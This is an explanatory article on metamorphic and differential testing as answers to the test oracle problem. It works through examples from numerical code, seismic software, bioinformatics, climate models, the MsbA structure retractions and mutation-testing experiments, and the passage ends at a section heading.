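# Metamorphic and Differential Testing as Ways to Evaluate Systems Without Known Answers

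## The test oracle problem and two ways around it

Metamorphic testing and differential testing are ways to find mistakes in software when nobody can say what the correct output would be. In metamorphic testing, a tester runs one program several times on related inputs and checks that the outputs relate to each other as correct outputs would. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two or more programs that do the same job and investigates any difference in their outputs. Software engineers developed both methods for ordinary programs, such as numerical routines and compilers (programs that translate source code into machine code). Researchers have since applied them to neural networks, language models and chess engines that play too well for people to judge their moves.

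To test a program, a tester picks an input, runs the program and decides whether the output is right. The test oracle is whatever supplies that decision, such as a table of known answers or an engineer with a calculator. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to work that William Howden published in 1978. An oracle is used to judge a program's output, not its code. A defect in the code is called a fault, and a wrong output that it causes is called a failure. A program can contain a fault for years without a failure if no user enters an input that triggers it.

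The oracle problem is the situation in which no oracle exists or using one costs too much.

### Why an oracle may be missing

In the classic account, the 1982 article *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described three kinds of program that leave a tester without a usable oracle. The first kind is written to find an answer that nobody has. Barr and colleagues quote Weyuker's remark that there would be "no need to write such programs, if the correct answer were known". The second kind produces more output than anyone can check, such as a ten-thousand-page printout, even though each figure may be easy to verify by hand. With the third kind, the testers believe they have an oracle but have misunderstood the task. They compare the output with the right answer to a different question, so checking more carefully doesn't make their verdicts reliable.

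In other cases, only part of an answer is easy to check. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. It is easy to confirm that the path follows existing links, but confirming that no shorter path exists is about as hard as the original problem.

Expert judgement is only a partial check on a program's output. An accountant who doesn't know a company's profit for the year can still reject a figure of $1,000 as absurd, but Weyuker pointed out that an expert may accept a wrong figure if it is plausible. If the true profit is $1.1 million and the program prints $1.0 million, the accountant would see nothing odd, and the wrong figure would go into the report.

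### Where a verdict can come from

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the kind of oracle they dealt with. The largest group, 317 publications, concerned specified oracles, which check a program against a formal statement of what it should do. For example, the specification for a stack, where the last data item added is the first removed, can include the rule that adding an item and then removing it leaves the stack unchanged, unless the stack was already full. A test then runs the two operations and compares the stack before and after.

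Another 245 publications concerned derived oracles, which testers build from sources other than a specification, such as documentation, earlier runs, or another version of the program. A common example is regression testing, where engineers run a new release on old inputs and check that the results haven't changed. Implicit oracles, the subject of 76 publications, need no knowledge of the task. If the program crashes, something is almost certainly wrong, although Barr and colleagues allow for exceptions such as systems whose purpose is to provoke crashes. The last 56 publications dealt with cases where no automatic oracle is available and a human has to judge the output. Research there mostly tries to reduce the effort this takes, for instance by generating test data that looks like real names and addresses instead of random strings.

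This scheme classes both metamorphic and differential testing as derived oracles. Differential testing clearly belongs there because its verdict comes from another program. Metamorphic testing is harder to classify. Barr and colleagues concede that a metamorphic relation is a property of the ideal function, which would make it part of the specification, but they class it as a derived oracle because testers in practice usually infer such relations by inspecting the program. This is risky because a relation inferred from faulty code may simply restate the fault.

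Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, update the scheme to cover oracles that a large language model writes and oracles in which a language model judges the output. They add a category absent from the older survey, in which the verdict rests only on what the model learned in training. Just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed use no specification to reach a verdict. They also rank comparison programs by independence, with an independently developed reference program first, a comparison among existing implementations second, and agreement among several programs from the same language model last. They describe this ranking as a conceptual argument and did not measure error rates to support it.

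### The two definitions

Write s for the correct function, the one that a program should compute, and f for the program itself. A metamorphic relation is a fact about s. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ, with n at least 2:

if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(s(x₁), …, s(xₙ)) must hold.

P is a condition on the inputs, and Q is a condition on the correct outputs. *GenMorph* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for pairs of inputs, which covers most relations in the literature. To apply a relation, a tester transforms an existing test input (the source input) into a follow-up input so that P holds between the two, then runs f on both and checks Q on the results. If Q fails, the tester has found a violation, and f is wrong on at least one of the inputs. If f were right on all of them, each f(xᵢ) would equal s(xᵢ), and Q would hold.

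Differential testing uses a second program instead of a second input. It runs two programs, f and g, both meant to compute s, on the same input x and checks whether f(x) = g(x). If x has only one right answer and the outputs differ, at least one program has failed.

Q can be a relation other than equality, and a metamorphic relation can involve more than two inputs. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of matrix multiplication, where A×B + A×C must equal A×(B + C), which involves two source inputs and one follow-up. It also describes a relation for search engines. A tester searches for some keywords, notices that the results include pages from Australian sites, and repeats the search for Australian sites only. Those Australian pages should reappear, and the restricted results should form a subset of the unrestricted ones. The tester needs the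 first results to write the follow-up query, so P also depends on an output, which slightly stretches the definition above.

Both methods got their names in print in 1998. Chen and colleagues argued that testers waste information by studying the tests that expose an error and ignoring the ones that pass, which may also be useful. Their first example is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by halving the list at each step. The list is 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, and the program has a bug that makes it skip one entry too many when it moves to the upper half. Given 25, it correctly returns position 6. The neighbours, 18 and 40, must then be at positions 5 and 7, but when Chen and colleagues look them up, the program reports both as absent. They called the method metamorphic because new tests evolve out of old ones.

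In that example the expected answers are known exactly, so an ordinary oracle would do. Their shortest-path example is closer to what the method became. A faulty program gives 34 as the shortest distance from point c to point a, and on a large network nobody can tell whether that is right. However, the distance from a to c must be the same, and if b is a point on the returned path, the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to it. Asking the program for these other distances exposes the fault.

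*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) came out of industrial work on checking C compilers against one another. It aimed to reduce the effort of evaluating test results. A machine can generate millions of test inputs, but no engineer can work out the expected output for each one. Comparing the programs' outputs replaces that work with computer time, and an engineer only has to look when the outputs disagree.

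Both differential and metamorphic testing had precursors. Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle in 1981, and Weyuker discussed it again in her 1982 article. A pseudo-oracle is a separately written program, ideally from another team or in another programming language, whose output the tester compares with that of the program under test. This is essentially differential testing, but someone had to write the second program for the purpose, while McKeeman used existing competing products and ran them on large numbers of machine-generated inputs. For metamorphic testing, *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work that checked numerical programs against mathematical identities. The 1998 report extended the approach from identities to relations of any type, including inequalities and subsets.

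Metamorphic testing has since become mainstream. Li and colleagues note that it is the only new testing method to enter an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard in the past two decades. AI researchers often call the same thing a consistency check, and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) explicitly presents its approach as an instance of metamorphic testing.

### The sine function as an example

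Segura and colleagues introduce the subject by asking whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12), a question few people could answer unaided. But sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, so a correct program must return the same value for 12 and for π − 12, whatever that value is. Two other identities can be used in the same way: sin(−x) = −sin(x), and sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, which is a form of Pythagoras's theorem.

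Suppose a faulty program returns 2·sin(x). Changing the sign of x changes the sign of the output, so the program satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x). Replacing x with π − x leaves the output unchanged, so it also satisfies sin(π − x) = sin(x). No number of random inputs will reveal the fault through these two relations. The identity with squares detects the fault on the first input, because both terms are four times too large and their sum is 4 instead of 1.

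A program that returns sin(3x) is harder to catch. It satisfies the sign relation for the same reason as before. It satisfies the reflection relation because 3π is an odd multiple of π, so sin(3π − 3x) equals sin(3x). It also satisfies the squares relation, because sin(3π/2 − 3x) equals −cos(3x) and squaring removes the minus sign, leaving sin²(3x) + cos²(3x) = 1. The program therefore passes all three checks on every input, yet at x = 0.5 it returns 0.997 when the true value is 0.479.

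The obvious response is to add a relation. One candidate, which Segura and colleagues cite from earlier work on fault tolerance, splits x into a + b and requires

sin(x) = sin(a)·sin(π/2 − b) + sin(π/2 − a)·sin(b).

For the program that returns sin(3x), the right-hand side equals −sin(3x), so this relation fails on almost every input and exposes the fault. However, a program that returns sin(5x) passes all four relations.

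| Program returns | sin(−x) = −sin(x) | sin(π − x) = sin(x) | Squares sum to 1 | Splitting x into a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·sin(x) | pass | pass | violation | violation |
| sin(3x) | pass | pass | pass | violation |
| sin(5x) | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Programmers are unlikely to write sin(5x) by accident, so one shouldn't read too much into this toy example. But how much a relation catches does depend on which mistakes programmers make. A commenter on *Oracles for Random Testing*, a blog post that lists ways to recognise a wrong output, recalls trying the identity with squares on real software and getting little from it. A slightly more complicated identity test did find a bug in a compiler's function for the length of a hypotenuse.

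Differential testing easily catches a program that computes sin(3x) instead of sin(x), provided that a second, correct sine program is available. The two outputs differ at nearly every x, but they match at 0°, 45°, 135° and 180°, so a tester who tried only those convenient angles would see no difference. If the second programmer had made the same mistake, the outputs would match at every angle and the test would miss the error.

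### Missed faults and false alarms

Segura, Towey and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic testing*, present the method as a way to know that a program is buggy without knowing whether a given output is correct. But a violation shows only that at least one output is wrong, so an engineer has to find out which by other means. In the list example above, the original answer was right and the follow-ups were wrong, while with 2·sin(x), both outputs are wrong at almost every input.

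With three or more programs, testers can take a majority vote on the output. McKeeman suggested scoring competing compilers by how often each disagrees with the majority, and leaving the dissenting compiler's developers to fix the bug or prove the majority wrong. The majority can be wrong, and voting works only if the programs seldom make the same mistake on the same input. The usual argument for expecting this assumes failure independence, meaning that one program's failure on an input makes another's no more likely. Experiments on separately written programs have since given reason to doubt that assumption.

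A pass proves even less than a violation. *Metamorphic Testing*, a later review of the field by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), defines metamorphic relations as necessary properties of the correct function. A correct program must have these properties, but many incorrect programs have them too, as sin(5x) does. Similarly, agreement between two programs doesn't prove that either is correct, because any fault they share will also make them agree.

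Barr and colleagues make this precise by comparing a real oracle, D, with a ground truth, G, which always gives the right verdict. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Accepting a wrong output is a missed fault and breaches soundness, while rejecting a correct one is a false alarm and breaches completeness. A valid metamorphic relation, checked in exact arithmetic, never raises a false alarm but almost always misses some faults. False alarms occur when the relation is not quite true, or not quite true of the inputs the tester used.

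Ayerdi and colleagues give an example from their work on generating relations automatically. The program pow(k, e) computes k to the power e, and a plausible relation is that lowering e by one must change the result. This is true for most values of k but false for 1, since 1⁸ = 1⁷, so a correct program will violate it. The same relation also misses a fault. Ayerdi and colleagues seeded a fault (put one in on purpose to see whether a test would catch it) by deleting one line of the program, which then returned 2 for 2⁸ and 8 for 2⁷. Both values are wrong, but they differ, so the relation is satisfied. A stricter relation, that dividing pow(k, e) by k must give pow(k, e − 1), catches the fault on the same inputs, because 2 divided by 2 is not 8.

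Inputs of zero also often break relations in correct programs. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) analyses simple arithmetic functions under the relation that multiplying the inputs by a constant greater than 1 must increase the output. Correct addition breaks this relation when both inputs are 0, and correct multiplication breaks it when either is. Differential testing can also flag correct programs, as when two shortest-path programs return different routes of equal length. McKeeman lists such harmless differences among the main issues for testers. Programs whose output varies randomly from run to run will break any relation that demands equality. For those, Barr and colleagues describe a variant of metamorphic testing that checks the relation by statistical analysis of the outputs.

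Rounding causes trouble even for the sine function. Computers store numbers, including π, to limited precision, so a correct sine routine may give values for x and π − x that differ in the last digits. Testers therefore set a tolerance, the largest difference at which they still count two outputs as equal. A tolerance handles small discrepancies, but some are large. Around x = 10¹⁷, neighbouring numbers in the standard 64-bit format are 16 apart, so the computer rounds π − x to exactly −x. The routine then correctly returns −sin(x) for the number it received, but the relation holds only if it returns sin(x).

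One remedy is to record more than two verdicts. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026), which deals with machine-learning models that stand in for scientific simulations, uses "fail" only for a violation inside the range where the relation is valid. It gives separate labels to a missing precondition, a transformed input outside the valid range, a result that depends on the tolerance, and a test with too little information for a verdict. This keeps the false alarms out of the bug reports, but testers still have to know the limits of the valid range.

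Ayerdi and colleagues aim for no false alarms, even if that means missing faults, because a person has to inspect every alarm by hand. The easiest way to avoid false alarms is to widen the tolerance, but each increase can let more faults through. With a tolerance of 0.001, a program that returns 1.0001·sin(x) passes the check that sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1, since its sum comes to 1.0002.

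## Scientific programs whose right answer nobody knows

Scientists often write programs to learn things they can't observe directly, such as the layout of rock under the seabed or the climate in fifty years, so they rarely have a correct answer to check the output against. Differential and metamorphic testing have both exposed faults in scientific software already in use.

### Seismic packages compared on the same data

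Oil companies decide where to drill partly from seismic surveys, in which a ship records echoes from the rock below. The raw recordings usually contain at least as much noise as signal. A software package therefore processes them in about 30 mathematical steps, each working on the output of the one before, so that a geologist can interpret the result. Rival companies kept their code secret, so the industry had separately written packages for the same job.

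Hatton and Roberts used this rivalry for a four-year experiment in differential testing, reported in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (1994). *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes the design. Nine packages, each of about 750,000 lines, processed the same marine survey. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the value of every setting. The main sequence had 14 steps, all based on published algorithms, and the experimenters compared the packages after each one. They put another 20 steps, for which each company had its own variant of the algorithm, on side branches so that they couldn't affect the main sequence.

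Nobody knew the right output, so no package served as the reference. At each data point, the experimenters measured how far each package's output was from the average output of all the packages, then averaged those distances. On this scale, differences became visible at around 5%.

| Stage of the main sequence | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|
| Reading the data from tape (points 1 and 2) | 0.001% |
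| Point 4 | about 8% |
| Points 6 to 10, with the heaviest computation | 30–100% |
| After a data-compression step | about 20% |
| Point 14, where the geologist sees the data | about 100% |

The first comparison checked the experiment itself. Reading the tape involves almost no arithmetic, and the packages agreed as closely as their number format allowed, so the comparison software was probably sound. Even at that stage, two packages contained subtle errors, which their developers later confirmed. Agreement improved after compression partly because compression averages out some of the differences.

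Hatton blames software faults for most of the disagreement. Some were easy to recognise because the data had moved by one or two time steps in many places, as happens when a programmer miscounts positions in an array. The experimenters corrected these shifts before measuring anything, so they don't appear in the table. On several occasions the experimenters also reported discrepancies to developers, who found a fault each time and eliminated the discrepancy by fixing it.

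Rounding seems too small an effect to explain the disagreement among the nine packages, even though small errors can grow over a long calculation. An earlier study moved a single seismic package between different computers and compilers, which changes the rounding, and the results still agreed to four significant figures, while the nine packages agreed to only one. Unclear specifications explain part of the disagreement on the side branches, where it was two to seven times worse, but they are a weaker explanation for the published algorithms. The developers traced only a handful of discrepancies to their source, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from faults.

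The experimenters also could not blame the disagreement on one bad package. One package did poorly throughout, but otherwise the furthest outlier changed from step to step, and the results fell into clusters, so a majority vote would have been hard to trust. The differences were large enough to matter commercially. Geologists were drawing conclusions that needed two or three reliable significant figures, and Hatton warns that a company could drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

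Hatton suspects that other fields are no better. In a parallel survey, automatic analysis of 55 Fortran packages found about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines, and earth science packages had fewer than average. These faults were misuses of the language that were likely to cause failures, not observed failures. Hatton admits that nobody had directly measured how closely such faults and failures are related.

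### Relations for gene networks, genomes and telemetry

Few fields have nine competing programs, and even where several exist, scientists may not know what to conclude when their results differ. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) describes this problem among developers of biological simulators, who compared their programs with one another but had no authoritative results to settle disputes. Chen, Ho and colleagues instead tried metamorphic relations on two open-source programs.

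The first, GNLab, simulates how genes switch one another on and off. Its input is a network in which each arrow from one gene to another has a weight between −1 (strong repression) and 1 (strong activation). Its output is the activity of every gene over time. Chen and colleagues wrote ten relations for it, including these three:

- Add a gene with no connections to the rest. The output for all the original genes must stay the same.
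- Add an arrow with weight zero. The whole output must stay the same.
- Raise the weight of an arrow that points to a gene. That gene's activity must rise.

The tests ran GNLab on a random network and on the real networks of yeast (477 genes) and the bacterium *E. coli* (1,306 genes). GNLab satisfied nine relations and violated the one about zero weights on all three networks.

The cause was a formula. GNLab converts an arrow's weight w into a number K = 2000 − 1950|w|, the activity at which the regulating gene has half its maximum effect. A stronger arrow gets a lower K, as it should. But at weight zero K is 2000, so a sufficiently active gene still influences its target through an arrow that is supposed to do nothing. With GNLab's default settings, a gene that nothing regulates settles at an activity of 1000. If the zero-weight arrow counts as activating, it multiplies the target's production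 by

1 + 1000⁴ / (1000⁴ + 2000⁴) = 1 + 1/17,

an increase of about 6%. At the activity of 50 where every gene starts, the same formula gives an increase of less than one part in a million. A tester who ran a very short simulation and ignored small differences would have missed the fault.

The programmer had coded this formula correctly, but the specification was wrong. Chen and colleagues note that tests derived from the specification might not have found the mistake. Differential testing could also have missed it if the second program used the same formula.

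The second program, SeqMap, takes short fragments of DNA, called reads, and finds where they fit on a genome, allowing a set number of mismatches. Anyone can check that a reported position fits. Checking that SeqMap hasn't overlooked a position is much harder, just as it is hard to confirm that no shorter path exists in a network. Several of the relations address these omissions:

- Append some of the reads to the end of the genome. SeqMap must now find each of them there.
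- Allow more mismatches. Every read that had a position before must still have one.
- Exchange the letters A, C, G and T according to a fixed rule, in both the reads and the genome. The same reads must match as before.

SeqMap satisfied all nine of its relations on five randomly generated source inputs, each with one follow-up per relation. These 45 comparisons are only modest evidence that the program is correct, although the relations did detect all three faults that Chen and colleagues seeded in it. *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard* later applied the method to BWA, Bowtie and Bowtie2, three widely used programs for the same task. Its relations express what users expect, so a program may violate them even when it works exactly as its developers intended. The study also examined how such violations could affect the next step, the search for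 genetic variants.

NASA used metamorphic testing on its Data Access Toolkit, a system in service that lets analysts query a large database of telemetry, the measurements that spacecraft and other equipment send back. *Metamorphic model-based testing applied on NASA DAT* (Lindvall, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) explains that analysts couldn't judge the answers because they didn't know the data, and the toolkit might transform it several times before they saw it. Other teams had tested individual functions and tried small cases by hand, but nobody had a way to test the whole system at full scale.

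Lindvall and colleagues based their relation on equivalent queries, which must return the same data. A tester could request a day of measurements in one query and then request the same day in two halves. Similarly, a search for records that are neither A nor B must give the same result as excluding A and then excluding B. This approach found several issues in the toolkit even though it had already been tested. *Agile metamorphic model-based testing* (2016), a follow-up on the same system, reported that the automated version was worth the effort. In *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century*, Chen and Tse (2021) list the toolkit among the method's practical uses, along with a storm-water model at the US Environmental Protection Agency and epidemic simulations at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

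The number of faults a set of relations detects depends on which scientific properties it covers. Researchers usually score a test method by the share of seeded faults it detects. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) argues that a single overall score hides too much, because a set of relations might detect most of the seeded faults and still miss that a simulation creates energy from nothing. The study therefore seeds faults that break particular scientific properties, such as conservation, convergence, or the rule that one quantity must rise with another, and reports the results by property. It tried the measure on 12 small scientific programs. Most of its evidence comes from seeded faults, with only a small set of real defects, so it is better evidence of gaps in the relations than of how many mistakes scientists would find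 in their own code.

### Choosing a tolerance

Exact equality is too strict a test for most numerical programs because of rounding. For example, rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A new compiler or processor may change this order. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) lists both as ordinary changes after which a climate model no longer reproduces its old output exactly.

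A toy computer that keeps only four significant digits shows why it is hard to choose a tolerance. Suppose a program adds five readings (1000, 5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4), whose true total is 1006.2. The metamorphic relation is that reordering the readings must not change the total. One version of the program is correct, and the other wrongly skips the last reading.

| Program | Total for 1000, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 5 | Total for 0.4, 0.4, 5, 1000, 0.4 | Difference |
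|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1005 | 1006 | 1 |
| Skips the last reading | 1000 | 1006 | 6 |

In the first order, the correct program loses all three small readings, because 1000.4 rounds back to 1000 each time. A tolerance of 0.5 would therefore raise a false alarm on the correct program, but a tolerance of 10 would let the faulty one pass.

We can calculate a better tolerance for this example. Between 1000 and 9999 the computer rounds to whole numbers, so each addition can be wrong by at most 0.5. Four additions can put a total off by up to 2, so two totals can differ by up to 4. A tolerance of 4 never raises a false alarm on these readings, and it catches the skipped reading. A fault that leaves the two totals within 4 of each other would still pass.

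For a program that performs billions of operations, a worst-case sum like this usually allows far too much error, because many rounding errors cancel out. Testers can instead measure how much the output varies when nothing important has changed. For example, when the seismic package moved between computers, its results agreed to only four significant figures, although its number format could hold about six. Requiring agreement to six figures would have rejected a sound package for running on a different machine, and requiring only one would have accepted the disagreement among the nine packages as normal.

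### Comparing climate simulations statistically

No fixed tolerance works for long in a chaotic simulation, because a tiny difference grows until two runs have entirely different weather. The Community Earth System Model, a widely used American climate model, gives identical output if it starts from the same conditions on the same computing system, but not after scientists move it to a new computer. They then have to decide whether the results differ because of an error or because the simulated climate naturally varies. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* warns that having experts compare the results by eye may be slow and subjective.

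Ensemble consistency testing replaces their judgement with a statistical one. *HECT* (2020), which proposes an improved version, outlines the procedure:

1. Scientists run a trusted version of the model many times, changing the initial temperatures by about 10⁻¹⁴ each time. These runs form the ensemble.
2. They use a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the combinations of output variables that account for most of the variation between the runs, and give each run a score on each combination.
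3. They run the new version a few times and score it in the same way.
4. If the new scores lie too far outside the range of the ensemble, the new version fails.

The first step relies on a statistical metamorphic relation. Changing the starting temperature by 10⁻¹⁴ may alter the weather on any given day, but it shouldn't alter the climate. The later steps amount to a differential test between the trusted version and the new one.

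Scoring combinations of variables also helps limit false alarms. If a tester checked 100 unrelated variables separately and flagged any value in the most extreme 5% of its normal range, a correct model would set off about five false alarms per run. In a real climate model, many variables rise and fall together, so the number of false alarms to expect would be hard to work out. However, *HECT* warns that the existing test discards information when it condenses the output, which makes it more likely to miss changes that really do alter the climate.

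*Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes a test used at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research to compare output from a new supercomputer, Cheyenne, with an ensemble of runs from its predecessor, Yellowstone. The test returns only a pass or a fail, which gives engineers little help in locating a problem in such a large code base. After one failure, finding the cause took data analysis, knowledge of climate science, experience with the code and some intuition.

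A pass means only that the new version statistically matches the old one, including its faults. The test also works only for changes that should not affect the simulated climate, such as a new compiler. When scientists improve the physics, they expect the results to differ.

The ensemble idea also helps with choosing a tolerance for a rewritten program. *CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (2026) presents a new implementation of the Community Land Model, which simulates soil, vegetation and the exchange of heat, water and carbon with the air. The new program runs on graphics processors. Both programs receive the same weather data as input, so its developers could compare the outputs value by value, for 32 variables at six-hour intervals over five simulated years. One of their measures is the root-mean-square error,

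RMSE = √[(1/N) · Σ (xₖ − rₖ)²],

where xₖ is a value from the new program, rₖ is the matching value from the original, and N is the number of pairs.

To decide how large an error was acceptable, the developers ran the original program several more times with changes of 10⁻¹⁴ and measured how far those runs strayed from its reference run. In principle all these runs are the same prediction, so an error of similar size in the new program is not evidence of a fault. They concluded that the new program is numerically indistinguishable from the original, which is strong evidence that the translation is faithful but not that the science is correct.

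### The fault behind five retracted papers

In December 2006, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute retracted three papers from *Science*, and two more retractions in other journals followed. The papers described the three-dimensional structures of MsbA and EmrE, proteins that carry substances across bacterial membranes. Proteins of this kind help bacteria resist antibiotics. Other researchers had cited the five papers 729 times, according to Gawrylewski's news report *Retractions unsettle structural bio*.

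To find a protein's structure, crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal of it and measure the intensity of thousands of reflected beams. Three whole numbers (h, k, l) label each beam, and each has a partner labelled (−h, −k, −l). If the crystal contains heavy atoms, the partners can differ slightly in intensity, and the sign of the difference helps to reconstruct a map of the protein. Jeffrey (2009) explains in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* that the group studying MsbA used its own program to convert intensities into amplitudes, and the program swapped the partners. This reversed the sign of every difference, so the resulting map was a mirror image of the correct one.

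The later stages of the work gave no clear sign of the mistake. Jeffrey took data for two proteins whose structures had caused no such trouble, deliberately reversed the signs, and processed both versions with a standard set of programs. The usual quality measures were almost the same for both versions, and a different set of programs gave similar results. Differential testing at this stage would have missed the mistake, because both programs would have received the swapped data and produced the same mirror image.

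A second program that performed only the conversion step would have exposed the fault immediately. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) counts any program as a reference if it performs some of the same functions as the one being tested. Jeffrey advises using well-tested, widely used software for such steps.

The choice of metamorphic relation would also have mattered. One natural relation is that swapping the intensities of two partners must swap their amplitudes. The faulty program satisfies this relation because it assigns the amplitudes to the wrong partners both before and after the swap. A better relation is that raising one beam's intensity must raise that beam's amplitude and leave its partner's unchanged. The faulty program would have raised the partner's amplitude instead.

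Nobody knew the structure of MsbA in advance, but the conversion was simple enough to check by hand, without metamorphic or differential testing. Apart from scaling and corrections, an amplitude is the square root of an intensity, so a pair of intensities of 100 and 81 should become amplitudes of 10 and 9. The faulty program would have returned 9 and 10.

Jeffrey thinks the group should still have caught the error when they interpreted the map. Natural proteins are built from amino acids of one handedness, so they don't fit a mirror-image map. The mismatch would have been hard to overlook in a sharp map, but the maps of MsbA were blurred. The finished model also fitted the measurements poorly. The group attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal and, for one structure, improved it by fitting 16 copies of the model at once. Using more copies had much the same effect as widening a tolerance,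 since a more flexible model can match the data better even when it is wrong.

Comparison with a known protein wouldn't necessarily have revealed the error. Part of MsbA resembles a protein called HisP, whose structure was already known. For one version of MsbA, Jeffrey found that the wrong structure matched HisP slightly better than the corrected one did, with a typical distance of 1.3 ångströms over 195 atoms, against 1.5 over 176. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) The group already knew about the resemblance when they built the model, which may have biased the result.

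Some researchers had doubts from the start. Christopher Higgins, who worked on the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that he "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Proof came in September 2006, five years after the first paper, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher, working in another laboratory, published a much clearer structure of a related protein.

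## Experiments on how many faults metamorphic relations catch

The cases above show which faults a check caught but not what share it missed, because nobody has a full list of the faults in a seismic package or a gene simulator. To measure a detection rate, researchers create known faults themselves. They use a tool to make hundreds of copies of a working program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. Then they run the test method on every copy. The share of copies in which it reports a problem is the detection rate, also called the mutation score. Some changes never affect the output, so even a perfect oracle may score below 100%.

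### A shortest-path program with three seeded faults

Suppose a program gives the shortest distance between two towns. The map has three two-way roads: A to B (2 km), B to C (3 km) and A to C (6 km). The shortest route from A to C goes through B and is 5 km. The program finds this route correctly, and each seeded fault is in the step that adds up the road lengths. The tester checks three relations: the distance from C to A must equal the distance from A to C, doubling every road's length must double the distance, and tripling every road's length must triple it.

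| Seeded fault | A to C | C to A | Roads doubled | Roads tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the first road | 3 | 2 (violation) | 6 (pass) | 9 (pass) |
| Starts the total at 1, not 0 | 6 | 6 (pass) | 11 (violation) | 16 (violation) |
| Reports the longest road, not the sum | 3 | 3 (pass) | 6 (pass) | 9 (pass) |

An oracle with the correct answer, 5, would reject all three copies. The relations catch two, a detection rate of 67%, and miss the longest-road fault. The tripling relation is redundant here because it catches only what doubling already caught.

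Replacing it with a different kind of relation helps more. B lies on the route from A to C, so the distances from A to B and from B to C must add up to the distance from A to C. The longest-road copy gives 2 and 3 for the two parts but 3 for the whole route, so this relation catches it. The relation also catches the other two faults, but none of the four relations would catch a copy that counted every road twice.

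Whether a relation catches a fault also depends on the input. If both roads on the route were 2 km long, the copy that leaves out the first road would return 2 in both directions and pass the reversal check.

### Student testers against an oracle

*How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) compared metamorphic relations with an oracle, using 4,733 seeded faults in five Java programs. The relations came from students at four universities who had no practical experience of testing and had never heard of metamorphic testing. After three hours of training, each student worked alone on one or two programs and had ninety minutes per program to write down as many relations as possible. Trainers discarded the invalid ones, which left 99 distinct relations.

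The original program served as the oracle. If a copy's output differed from the original's on the same input, the oracle had detected the fault. At the other extreme, a tester with no oracle and no relations would notice only crashes. Liu and colleagues placed metamorphic testing between the two with the score

(m − c) / (o − c),

where m is the number of seeded faults that the relations detect (including any that cause a crash), c is the number that crashes alone reveal, and o is the number that the oracle detects. A score of 0 means the relations add nothing to watching for crashes, and a score of 1 means they do as well as the oracle. In the shortest-path example nothing crashes, so the score is (2 − 0) / (3 − 0), or 0.67.

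Each method was limited to about 1,000 test inputs. The oracle checked 1,000 random inputs, while metamorphic testing had to split its total between source and follow-up inputs. With 16 relations that each needed one follow-up per source input, that total would cover only 58 source inputs.

| Program | Lines of code | Seeded faults | Valid relations | Relations needed to score 0.9 | Score with all relations |
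|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the nearest stored points to a sample | 153 | 698 | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Simplifying a finite automaton (an abstract machine used to recognise patterns) | 929 | 1,660 | 16 | 4 | 1.03 |
| Packing items of different value into several knapsacks | 808 | 1,905 | 27 | 4 | 1.02 |
| Multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros | 259 | 212 | 22 | 3 | 1.18 |
| Choosing sets that together cover every item | 211 | 258 | 18 | 6 | 1.00 |

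So three to six relations were enough, on average, to close 90% of the gap in fault detection between watching for crashes and having an oracle. The average was taken over arbitrary selections from the students' relations, although the paper's conclusion describes the relations as diverse.

The scores above 1 arose because the oracle in this experiment did not check the follow-up inputs, some of which triggered faults that the random inputs had missed. An oracle checking the same inputs as a valid relation would detect every fault that the relation detects. For three of the programs, the added follow-up inputs made up for the relations being a weaker check than the oracle.

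The 99 relations' scores varied widely when each was used alone. Of these relations, 55 scored at least 0.5, including 19 that scored at least 0.9, but 14 scored below 0.1, so a tester who relied on one relation could easily have picked a nearly useless one.

Individual students' relations also varied in how well they substituted for an oracle. Some students worked on two programs, so there were 51 sets of relations, each by one student for one program. Thirty of these sets scored at least 0.9, but three scored below 0.3. For three of the five programs, the oracle detected significantly more faults than a single student's relations did. Pooling the relations of two or three students usually fixed this, and every team of four to seven scored at least 0.95.

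Liu and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments that compared metamorphic testing with assertion checking, in which programmers write conditions into the code that must hold whenever a run reaches them. Metamorphic testing consistently detected more faults but required extra runs.

### Why varied relations beat numerous ones

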